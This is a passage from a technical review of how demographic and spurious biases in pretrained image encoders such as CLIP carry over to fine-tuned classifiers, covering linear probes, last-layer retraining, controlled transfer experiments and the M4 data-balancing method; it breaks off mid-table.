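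They also showed that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the noise in both groups (errors that even the best rule would make), the distance between the groups' feature distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Making the features group-blind reduces only the distance between the distributions.

In an experiment on US census data, Zhao and Gordon found that discouraging a network from encoding gender did little to equalize its error rates for men and women. They trained the network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, and added a penalty whenever a second network could infer gender from its features. The heaviest penalty reduced the demographic parity difference from 18.9 points to 2.8. However, the difference in error rates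 only fell from 11.5 to 11.2 points, and the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

### A worked example of a linear probe

The theorems limit what a classifier could do with biased features, but not what training will make it do. An invented example shows how a linear probe arrives at its weights. The task is to recognise painting, and half the images show it. A frozen encoder outputs two numbers per image:

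- a task cue, +1 if the person seems to be painting and −1 if not, which matches the label 80% of the time for men and women alike;
- a gender feature, +1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

In the training labels, 80% of the people painting are women and 80% of the others are men, so the gender feature also matches the label 80% of the time. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a probe, adds up weighted evidence on the scale of log-odds. A feature that is right 80% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the best weight on each feature is ln 4, or about 1.39:

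log-odds of painting = 1.39 × cue + 1.39 × gender.

When the two agree, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. When they conflict, they cancel out, so a man who is visibly painting gets even odds, as does a woman who is visibly not painting. If the probe breaks ties at random, it correctly classifies 90% of the women who paint and 40% of the men who do.

If the developer instead collects or reweights the labels so that painting is independent of gender, gender carries no evidence about the label and its weight falls to zero. The probe then recognises 80% of the painters in both groups. The encoder has not changed, and a separate probe could still predict gender from its features perfectly.

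If the labels stay the same but the cue is right only 60% of the time for women, instead of 80%, the probe recognises 60% of the women who paint and 80% of the men. Reweighting the data can change how strongly the probe relies on the cue, but it can't make the cue more accurate. Giving weight to gender doesn't help either, because gender is unrelated to the label. The probe could be equally accurate for both groups only if it did worse on men.

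| Task labels | Cue reliability, women / men | Painters recognised, women / men | Accuracy on similar data, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow gender 80% of the time | 80% / 80% | 90% / 40% | 80% / 80% |
| Independent of gender | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Independent of gender | 60% / 80% | 60% / 80% | 60% / 80% |
| Follow gender 80% of the time | 60% / 80% | 100% / 0% | 80% / 80% |

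The last row combines the weaker cue with the original labels. Averaged over both groups, the cue is now weaker evidence than gender, so the probe relies on gender alone and labels all the women as painting and none of the men. Its accuracy is still 80% for both groups, because the stereotype holds for 80% of each group in these data. Balancing the labels would therefore appear to create an accuracy gap.

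With a frozen encoder, association bias should depend largely on the task labels, while a performance gap caused by missing information should persist whatever labels the probe trains on. Missing information doesn't explain every performance gap, however. A linear probe nearly closed CLIP's gap in identifying race on FairFace, so the features must already have contained the necessary information.

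The prediction about association bias also assumes that the encoder represents the cue and gender separately. An encoder that output only their sum would give 2 for a woman who seems to be painting, −2 for a man who does not, and 0 for everyone else. No classifier could then distinguish a man who seems to be painting from a woman who does not, because both get 0. Even if it were trained on labels independent of gender, a probe would recognise 90% of the women painting and 40% of the men, the same gap as before.

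Real encoders output hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate one feature from another. In image classification, a spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't predict it for some groups. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that identifying and removing such features from pre-trained encoders improved linear classifiers' accuracy on the group where it was lowest. It also disentangled the spurious features from the rest in most of the encoders.

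### Refitting the last layer in practice

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a repair for ordinary image classifiers that works much like the balanced probe. The repair keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. One test case is a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The largest of its four combinations of bird and background has 3,498 training images, and the smallest has 56.

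Later work found that refitting could help even when nobody had balanced the data by group. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using four datasets, including CelebA hair colour. They found that refitting helped mainly because the refitting data had better group balance. Their evidence did not support their initial hypothesis, that the benefit was a side effect of how networks compress their training examples. When the refitting data had the same balance as the original training set, refitting did no better than ordinary training. This fits the worked example, in which the gender weight depends on the labels.

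The method also depends on what the features contain. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) observes that networks sometimes discard important information towards the last layer. Fitting a classifier to selected features from all the layers significantly improved accuracy for the worst-off group on several benchmarks, so an encoder may have extracted information that is missing from its final features. On medical data, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that refitting could raise the worst group's accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill and colleagues used networks that had already trained on the task, so their results are only indirect evidence about a probe on CLIP without fine-tuning.

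### Why fine-tuning on little data leaves most features alone

Full fine-tuning removes the restriction that the encoder can't change, but it doesn't change all features equally. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simplified network in which a matrix B turns an input x into features and a vector v turns the features into a prediction. At each training step, an image x with label y changes B in proportion to

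v × (y − prediction) × xᵀ.

Because of the factor xᵀ, training on an image x changes the features Bu only for inputs u that are not perpendicular to x. If a new input u is perpendicular to every training image, then xᵀu = 0 for each of them and Bu never changes. With 10,000 input dimensions and 200 training images, fine-tuning can change B along at most 200 directions, which leaves at least 9,800 unchanged. The factor (y − prediction) also shrinks as the classifier fits the labels, and a large network can fit a small set of labels with little change to its weights. Both effects keep an encoder close to its pre-trained state when task data are scarce, so any bias in its features would largely remain available to the classifier.

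Available bias may still not appear in the predictions, because fine-tuning also changes v. Fine-tuning usually starts from a random v, whose early errors alter the features of images like those in the training set but not the features of other images. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Because the final v is fitted to the altered features, it can fail on the unaltered ones. A fine-tuned system could therefore keep an old bias or acquire a new error for people unlike those in the task data.

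Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on real networks, some of them versions of CLIP, using ten pairs of training data and test data from a different source. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probes on data like the training set (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on data from other sources (59.3% against 66.2%). Fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning from it gave the best averages on both, 85.7% and 68.9%. On a task with 17 animal categories, this method also changed the features much less than full fine-tuning alone, moving them an average distance of 0.0011 instead of 0.0188 for images like the training set.

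The features were much less clearly divided into changed and unchanged than in the simplified model. On the animal task, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of differently sourced images by 0.0167, almost as far as it moved those of the other images. None of these experiments measured demographic bias.

With enough data, fine-tuning can improve the features themselves, which no reweighting of a probe can do. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, this lets fine-tuning fit data like the training set better than a probe does if the pre-trained features are imperfect. In the painting example, an encoder fine-tuned on enough images of women painting could learn a better cue for them, and the performance gap could close. The amount of task data should therefore affect both kinds of bias, as should the correlation between labels and gender. Controlled experiments can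 vary the two separately.

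## Controlled experiments with image classifiers whose pre-training bias is known

In two studies, published in 2022 and 2023, researchers tested for bias transfer by pre-training networks with and without a known bias and then training them on the same tasks. These are the cleanest causal tests, but the networks were image-only. Most were ResNets (an older family of convolutional networks), and none were trained on captions or on anywhere near as many images as CLIP's 400 million. Applying the results to image-text encoders is therefore an inference.

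### A planted bias

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) began with a bias that would not arise by accident. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, where dogs account for 118 of the 1,000 classes, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures could learn that a yellow square indicates a dog. They trained a second network on the original pictures and then adapted both to other image-classification tasks, using training images with no yellow squares.

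To measure the bias, they took the test images that an adapted classifier labelled correctly, added the square, and computed

P(label is wrong with the square | label was right without it).

A square can cause errors in any classifier by covering part of the picture, so the baseline is the network trained on the original pictures. Salman and colleagues also used task data in which the square appeared equally often in every class, to try to remove the bias.

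| Squares in the task's training images | Frozen encoder with a new last layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bias carries over | Bias carries over, but more weakly |
| Spread evenly over the classes | Part of the bias remains | Bias disappears |

The error rates appear only in plots, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. The upper row is consistent with the theory that training leaves features unchanged if the task data never activate them. In the lower row, where the task data do contradict the bias, only the network with all its weights trainable fully corrected it.

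Planting the square in more of the dog pictures made the original classifier more sensitive to it but had no consistent effect on the adapted classifiers. The bias carried over to them even when only a small fraction of the pre-training images had the square. If demographic biases behave the same way, the strength of a bias in an encoder may be a poor predictor of its strength after adaptation, even when the encoder's bias causes the later one.

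### Biases involving people

Salman and colleagues then replaced the square with features that occur naturally in photographs. They pre-trained a network to tell cats from dogs on COCO pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal, none of which included a person. The finished classifier was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

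Their experiment on age and gender studies a bias closer to those found in CLIP. They pre-trained networks to classify CelebA portraits as young or old, using either a balanced set or one with an excess of young women and old men. They then fine-tuned each network on one of three new sets of portraits with the same labels.

| Set of portraits | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
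| Biased pre-training | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced pre-training | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Task data, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Task data, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Task data, 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender does not predict age in any of the three task sets, but the networks with biased pre-training always ended up more sensitive to gender than those with balanced pre-training, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. A gender bias therefore persisted after training on 10,000 balanced images, although full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the yellow square's effect.

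This is strong evidence that a demographic bias can persist, but the set-up was unusual. Pre-training used only 10,000 images, the same number as the downstream task, and both stages trained the network to distinguish young from old. An encoder like CLIP learns from far more data, and its training does not focus on the task a developer later chooses.

In their last set of experiments, Salman and colleagues tested whether biases from ordinary ImageNet training carry over. An ImageNet classifier tends to predict "chainlink fence" if a picture has a chain-like pattern over it, and "tennis ball" if it contains a round yellow shape. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, none of them fences or balls. Adding the chain pattern or the yellow shape to the test pictures skewed the network's predictions towards particular classes, but had no such effect on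 a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the two networks differed in all of their pre-training, not only in one bias, but it does show that a bias can carry over without being deliberately planted.

### When the starting network matters

Those experiments establish that transfer can happen. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, investigated when it does. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to classify the gender of people in CelebA portraits, which gave it as strong a focus on gender as possible. They also trained three control networks to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network to recognise one of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images.

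They chose attributes that are labelled consistently in CelebA and look similar in men and women, which excluded "young", for example. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. Because this difference depends on each classifier's cut-off, they set the cut-off so that the share of positive predictions matched the true share of positives.

The gender network led to more bias than the most biased of the three controls for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), but not for the other seven. Because this is a demanding test, pre-training may still have had some influence on those seven.

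Wang and Russakovsky then examined two factors that might distinguish the four attributes. The first was the correlation between the attribute and gender in the task data. They expressed it as the proportion of women among the people with the attribute, so 50% means no correlation if the data contain equal numbers of men and women. The second was salience, meaning how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, they trained a classifier on images in which the two always coincided, so it could use either to get the right answer. They then tested it on images in which the two did not coincide, to see which it had learned better.

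The analysis covered 22 cases, with each attribute at its natural correlation level and at 80%. Pre-training on gender did more harm when gender was a useful clue to the label (correlation, estimated effect 2.19, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and when it was easier to see than the attribute itself (salience, 1.30, 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide, so the analysis gives stronger evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

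Finally, Wang and Russakovsky varied the size of the fine-tuning set from 16 images to about 130,000. For earrings, the gender network and the control became similarly biased at around 512 images. For eyebags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender, they needed around 4,096. A network with no pre-training was less biased than either but also less accurate, until all three converged when trained on the full dataset. Starting from random weights is therefore an unattractive way to avoid inherited bias on small datasets, where developers most need pre-training.

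More fine-tuning data did not always help. In a second experiment, Wang and Russakovsky pre-trained one network to classify gender and another to recognise outdoor parks, then fine-tuned both to recognise objects in COCO. On a half of the dataset chosen for its strong correlation between objects and gender, the difference in bias amplification between the two networks grew when fine-tuning images increased from 1,000 to 10,000. They suspect that gender was so useful on these skewed data that the network benefited from continuing to learn the correlation. On the less skewed half, the choice of network made little difference. Developers therefore cannot use the figures of 512 and 4,096 images, which describe two facial attributes, as general thresholds.

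### Repairing the task data

If useful correlations help an inherited bias survive, weakening those correlations in the task data should reduce that bias. Wang and Russakovsky tested this on eyebags, using a fixed test set in which women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. They fine-tuned on 1,024 images and varied the proportion of women among the people with eyebags, either by selecting different images, to simulate collecting new data, or by reweighting the existing ones. The table shows the results for MoCo, an encoder pre-trained without labels, which was the most accurate and the most biased of the starting points they tried.

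| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | New images: AUC | New images: false positive difference | Reweighted images: AUC | Reweighted images: false positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test set) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At first, the classifier's false positive rate was 46 points higher for men than for women. A shift from 20% to 30% in the fine-tuning data cut the difference to 27 points with no measurable loss in AUC, and a shift to 40% nearly eliminated it with a small loss. Reweighting, which requires no new photographs, achieved much of the same improvement. With only 128 images, larger shifts were necessary.

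Results on COCO were similar but less regular. With 5,000 images, an encoder pre-trained to recognise places identified chairs more accurately than MoCo (an AUC of 0.84 against 0.81) but had a larger false positive difference (−0.024 against −0.015). Raising the proportion of women among the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the places encoder's difference to −0.002, while its AUC stayed at 0.84. A developer could therefore choose the more accurate encoder and correct its bias afterwards.

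These figures measure all of the downstream bias, not only the part that came from pre-training. When four times as many men as women have eyebags in the task's training data, any network can use gender to help predict eyebags, whatever its initial weights. The experiment shows that developers can reduce the total bias by changing the task data. It doesn't show whether a more biased and a less biased encoder would give the same result after that change, which Salman and colleagues tested for age.

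### Groups missing from pre-training

Wang and Russakovsky also studied performance gaps that arise when pre-training leaves out some of the people or objects a system will later encounter. They built artificial categories from pairs of facial attributes, such as "light hair" for people with blond or brown hair. One network learned only the first attribute of a pair during pre-training, and another learned only the second. Both then trained on the combined category, with equal numbers of positive examples for each attribute.

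Across 12 such pairs, the network that had not learned the second attribute was worse at recognising it. Its AUC was 0.124 lower than the other network's with 128 fine-tuning images and 0.036 lower with 1,024, a difference that was still statistically significant. The amount of task data therefore affects performance gaps as well as associations.

Changing the mix of images again helped the disadvantaged network. Raising the second attribute's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% brought that network up to the other's original level for six of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and for eight with 1,024.

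A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of pictures of everyday objects. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two networks to recognise 15 types of object. One was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on GeoDE, a newer collection designed to be geographically diverse. Of the 128 fine-tuning images, 90% came from COCO, whose pictures are mostly from richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. On Dollar Street pictures, the ImageNet network was correct 8.4% of the time and the GeoDE network 13.1%. When Dollar Street supplied 20% of the fine-tuning images, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%.

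The change amounted to about 13 extra pictures, and it improved the result more than switching to the better encoder did. But the 13.1% comes from a GeoDE network fine-tuned on the original mix. That network might also have improved with the extra pictures, so the test doesn't show that the choice of encoder stopped mattering. All three accuracies are also low. The pictures show objects, not people, so the test bears only indirectly on demographic performance gaps.

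### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Salman and colleagues stress that bias can survive even when the task data don't contain it, while Wang and Russakovsky stress how easily task data can correct it. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the conclusions differ because Salman and colleagues froze most of their network's layers. That explains the yellow square, whose effect survived balanced task data only when the encoder was frozen, but not the age experiment, in which the gender bias also survived full fine-tuning on balanced portraits.

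The amount of task data doesn't explain the difference either. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 portraits, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for the effect of pre-training on eyebags to fade.

The type of pre-training bias is a more plausible explanation. Salman and colleagues' network learned to classify age from data in which gender predicted age, so it may have formed features that mixed the two. Those features were already useful when it was trained on age again, so there was little pressure to separate them. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned only to classify gender, so it had to develop new features to recognise earrings, and these could replace gender as the basis for its predictions. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

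Training intensity may also have contributed. Wang and Russakovsky tuned the learning rate and other settings for each fine-tuning task. Salman and colleagues used fixed settings for the portraits, with 20 passes through 10,000 images in batches of 1,024, or only about 200 weight updates. Longer training might have removed more of the bias.

The two studies use different criteria for success. Salman and colleagues count any remaining difference between a biased and an unbiased starting network as transfer. When Wang and Russakovsky tested their repair, they measured the size of the remaining gap and how much accuracy was lost in reducing it. A small inherited bias could therefore count as transfer by the first criterion and as an acceptable result by the second.

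### Refitting only the last layer

Frozen encoders did not fully overcome the bias from the yellow square even with balanced task data, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson were more optimistic about frozen features in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one test, they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 1% of the images show blond men. They tried several ways of training the features and measured accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour had the lowest accuracy.

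| How the features were trained | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then CelebA | Original | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, then CelebA | Refitted on balanced data | 88.3% |
| CelebA only | Refitted on balanced data | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | Refitted on balanced data | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then full fine-tuning on balanced data | Trained with the rest | 84.4% |

The features are the same in the top two rows, so the low initial accuracy came from how the last layer weighted them. Kirichenko and colleagues even removed all the blond men from the CelebA data used to train the features. Worst-group accuracy was then 21.7% with the original last layer and 89.0% after they refitted that layer on balanced data that included blond men.

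The bias here came from CelebA itself, not from an earlier stage of training, so this does not contradict the evidence for bias transfer. The row for ImageNet features is the closest to a linear probe on a general-purpose encoder, and its result is much weaker. Full fine-tuning on balanced data outperformed that probe by 11 points, presumably because it could adapt the features to the task.

Wang and Russakovsky also point out that their own experiments mostly concerned developers with 128 or 1,024 images, while Kirichenko and colleagues could use all of CelebA, about 130,000 images.

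Le and colleagues found an obstacle that matches the theoretical case in which an encoder mixes two features. They studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had coloured patches on the skin. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94% to 78%. Some of the units the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

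The same method also worked less well for demographic groups in a recent benchmark. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested it on six datasets with labels for gender, race, age or skin type, and on the bird photographs often used to study spurious correlations. They compared it with carefully tuned ordinary training. On the bird photographs, refitting reduced the accuracy gap between backgrounds from 2.9 to 1.5 points. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, the gap between men and women barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.74 points. On the other five demographic datasets, the gap was slightly or clearly larger after refitting.

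Tan and colleagues warn that correlations between objects and backgrounds may be easier to fix than real gaps between groups of people. Their results fit the prediction that balanced labels correct a misleading association more readily than a gap caused by missing information. *SWiFT* (2025) nevertheless reports that tuning only the last layer generally gave higher AUC and lower bias than full fine-tuning, which may have overfitted to the biased features the network had already learned. Updating more weights makes it possible to remove a bias but doesn't guarantee it.

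### From ResNets to CLIP

Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square experiment on CIFAR-10 with several standard architectures, and the results suggest caution in generalising from one network to others. The bias carried over in all of them when the encoder was frozen. With full fine-tuning, it appeared weaker in every other architecture than in ResNet-18, which they used in their main experiments. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet-50, and they cite this comparison as a reason to expect similar results across architectures. But they used full fine-tuning, for which the comparison supports that expectation less well than it does for frozen encoders.

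CLIP's pre-training differs in ways that could make bias either less or more likely to carry over. A network trained only to classify gender has few other features to build on, whereas CLIP has learned to match pictures with captions about almost anything. A model fine-tuned from CLIP could therefore learn to use better predictors than gender more quickly. But CLIP's features also work well on many tasks from the start, so fine-tuning may change them less, and any biases they contain could persist.

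Later research has not settled the matter. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes bias transfer as studied mostly in language models and names Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision, though it omits Wang and Russakovsky. Ramos and colleagues did study CLIP, but they compared existing models with different levels of bias instead of introducing a bias into one.

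The closest recent experiments on newer architectures study non-demographic biases. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examines how much transformers rely on where things appear in an image. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet relied on position slightly less than networks trained on the task alone. One proposed explanation is that the pre-trained networks had difficulty readjusting the position bias they had already learned. If so, the effect of pre-training persisted, but it reduced the final bias.

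*SpurLens* (2025) reports linear probes on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal assistant. The probes recognised objects less reliably in pictures without the usual accompanying cues. This gap varied greatly between object classes and narrowed with more training images. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar dependence on sample size, but in *SpurLens* the encoder was frozen and only the probe was trained.

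Other researchers have reversed the design by starting with an unbiased network and then training it on biased data. *From Fake to Real* (2023) proposes pre-training on synthetic images in which all groups are equally common, then training on real images. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) takes a similar approach but freezes the encoder in the second stage, because fine-tuning the whole network on biased images could bring the bias back.

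## How associations inside the encoder change with further training

The controlled experiments tested for transfer directly, but they used image-only networks. Two other studies tracked bias inside CLIP during training. Ranjit and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and five image-only networks on ordinary recognition tasks and compared their gender associations before and after. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch, switching between original and balanced data partway through. Neither study measured demographic bias in the predictions of a system adapted to a new task, so they address only the first part of bias transfer, which is whether the encoder's bias persists through further training.

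### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Ranjit and colleagues compared CLIP with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were trained on its standard set of 1,000 labelled classes, and BiT, which has the same design as ResNet-50, on a larger set of 21,000 classes. MoCo and SimCLR, also ResNet-50s, were trained on the 1,000-class images without labels. The researchers fine-tuned each model to list the objects in a photograph, using either COCO or Open Images, which is larger and noisier.

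They then ran embedding association tests on the models fine-tuned on Open Images. The tests compared 150 pictures of men and 150 of women with pictures of sports equipment, cars, mammals and fashion accessories. The published results label the first set "surfboard", but the described collection has no surfboard set, so the label presumably refers to the sports pictures. A positive effect size in the table means sports equipment or cars lay closer to men than fashion accessories did.

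| Model | Sports against fashion, before | After | Cars against fashion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| BiT | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| MoCo | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| SimCLR | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

CLIP began with the strongest stereotypes. Fine-tuning reduced its sports association by 43% and its car association by 21%, but both remained highly significant.

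CLIP's other four comparisons changed less uniformly. The difference between sports equipment and mammals stayed at about 0.55, the one between cars and mammals rose from 0.30 to 0.69, and the remaining two reversed. The six results are not independent, because they all come from the same four sets of object pictures, and together they form a ranking. Before fine-tuning, sports equipment leaned most towards men, followed by cars, mammals and fashion accessories. Fine-tuning swapped the first two and the last two, but sports equipment and cars still leaned more towards men than mammals and fashion accessories did.

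It is harder to say how much of CLIP's remaining association came from pre-training. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SimCLR started with little or no car association and finished between 0.33 and 0.37, so they apparently learned one from Open Images, and CLIP could have too. But if the task data alone determined the result, all six models should have ended up about equally biased. Instead, CLIP and BiT had the strongest car associations both before and after further training.

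That pattern fits the idea that bias persists, but CLIP and BiT may instead have learned more of the associations in Open Images. They also learned the new task best, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.40 and 0.42, against 0.28 to 0.33 for the others. Learning more from Open Images would help to explain why BiT's stereotypes grew stronger, which persistence alone cannot explain.

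Ranjit and colleagues also suggest, citing MoCo, that pre-training without labels can produce less biased associations, but their association tests don't support this. MoCo, SimCLR and ResNet-50 have the same design and were pre-trained on the same pictures. Before further training, MoCo had the strongest associations of the three, and ResNet-50, the only one pre-trained with labels, had the weakest.

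### What the transfer scores add

Ranjit and colleagues also calculated bias transfer scores, which measure how well the similarities between sets of pictures kept their order. The scores below compare pictures of an object alone with pictures of the same object and a person.

| Model | Fine-tuned on COCO | Fine-tuned on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
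| SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| BiT | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

They interpret high scores as evidence that a model kept its biases. But ResNet-50 matched CLIP's 0.87 on COCO, even though it had shown almost no gender association in the tests above. BiT is a clearer counterexample. Before fine-tuning on COCO, its vectors for cars alone were closer to those for cars with men than to those for cars with women. Afterwards the two similarities were about equal, yet BiT's transfer score was still 0.80.

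The scores are also based on very little data, since the published p-values imply that each correlation used only nine pairs of picture sets for COCO and 12 for Open Images. Those totals would fit comparing each object with men, with women, and with random pictures as a control. The controls could raise the scores considerably. If the random pictures were always the least similar to the objects, and fine-tuning completely shuffled the order of all the other pairs, the score would still average about 0.67 for either collection, slightly above CLIP's actual score on Open Images. ResNet-18's score of 0.07 is too low for the random pictures to have ranked last in every model, but a moderately high score is weak evidence that gender associations survived.

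Most models scored higher on COCO, and Ranjit and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset is more likely to replace old associations with new ones. This is plausible, since Wang and Russakovsky found that the effect of pre-training faded with more task data. However, the two sets of scores also come from different test pictures. Models fine-tuned on COCO were tested on 206 hand-picked COCO pictures, including only six of women with cars, while models fine-tuned on Open Images were tested on 1,925 pictures that nobody had checked by hand. Each model was also fine-tuned only once on Open Images.

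Small, fixed picture sets are risky because the pictures differ in more than gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tested five variants of CLIP on photographs with altered backgrounds, objects, colours or lighting. Altering colours typically changed the measured gender skew by less than 5%, but altering backgrounds changed which models ranked as more biased. If the pictures of women with cars had different backgrounds from those of men with cars, fine-tuning could change the measured association just by changing how the model represents backgrounds.

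### How M4 balances the data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had much more control over what their models learned. They trained each CLIP model on one billion image-text pairs from the web and repeated each set-up with three random seeds. Some models trained on only the original data or only a balanced version. Others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training.

To balance the data, they developed an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. A classifier first labels the perceived gender and occupation of people in each image, and a word search does the same for the caption. M4 keeps the two sets of labels separate because combining them can hide a correlation that exists within the images or within the captions. It then assigns each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that pair. The weights should satisfy two conditions for each group:

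average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0, for every occupation.

Here s is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the occupation is present. The first condition gives each group its target share of the data. The second does the same within each occupation, which removes the correlation between group and occupation.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 people.

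| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 30 | 10 |
| Others | 30 | 30 |

With a target of 50% women, M4 would keep one in three male managers (q = 1/3) and everyone else (q = 1). That leaves 40 men and 40 women, with ten managers in each group. Any other set of weights that meets both conditions keeps fewer than 80 people. In the real data, M4 could keep about 90% of the pairs.

Solving for billions of weights at once would be impractical, so M4 processes examples one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each condition. If the sample so far contains too many male managers, the penalty grows and later examples of male managers get lower weights.

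Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also made a version that balances gender against 42 proxies, such as "briefcase", "computer" and "tools", which a language model had suggested as links between gender and occupation. They worried that CLIP might associate pilots with men even in data where the two are uncorrelated, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

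### The last data seen and the total seen

Representation bias, the overall lean towards "man" or "woman", depended strongly on the data used last in training, even when that data made up only 10% of the total. A short final stage on balanced data could therefore largely correct the bias, and one on the original data could bring it back.

To measure association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared how strongly CLIP linked each occupation with pictures of men and with pictures of women, then averaged the absolute differences across occupations. This bias, by contrast, rose or fell gradually with the total training time on each version of the data, and the order of the versions made little difference. The team therefore recommends balancing the data from the start.

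The study doesn't test why the two biases differ, but their definitions suggest a reason. Representation bias is an average preference across all pictures. If CLIP favours "man" by about the same amount in every picture, one uniform shift towards "woman" would correct it. That shift would leave CLIP just as likely to link nurses with women and managers with men. Correcting those links requires a separate change for each occupation, and only training pairs that involve an occupation help to correct its link.

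Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models that produced larger vectors and trained on more data. This makes sense because the test used random ImageNet pictures, mostly of objects. If computers appear mainly with men in the training data, CLIP may associate a picture of a computer with "man" even when nobody is in it. Balancing the data so that computers are no more common with men than with women removes that cue.

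But adding the proxies made association bias worse than it was when M4 balanced only gender and occupation. Every proxy adds another condition for M4 to satisfy, and sometimes no set of weights satisfies them all. M4 then allows some violations, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think that it probably met the conditions on gender and occupation less closely as a result. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen an association, so competition between conditions may not be the whole explanation.

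These results appear in plots without exact values, and the evidence for a gradual change comes from only a few switching points, so a sudden change between 10% and 90% of training could have gone unnoticed. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found that gender bias in the Pythia family of language models could emerge suddenly, without a matching change in performance. Stopping the training of one model early would have improved its fairness score by 92.5% and lowered its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%.

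Even balancing the training data from the start left much of the association bias in place. In a separate experiment, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used ten billion examples, with and without balancing, to train SigLIP, a newer encoder that is trained to predict whether an image and caption match. They then gave it pairs of images, one of a man and one of a woman, and recorded which it matched to a given occupation. Without bias, it would pick men and women equally often. The table gives the difference between the two rates, in percentage points, for the most biased occupation.

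| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
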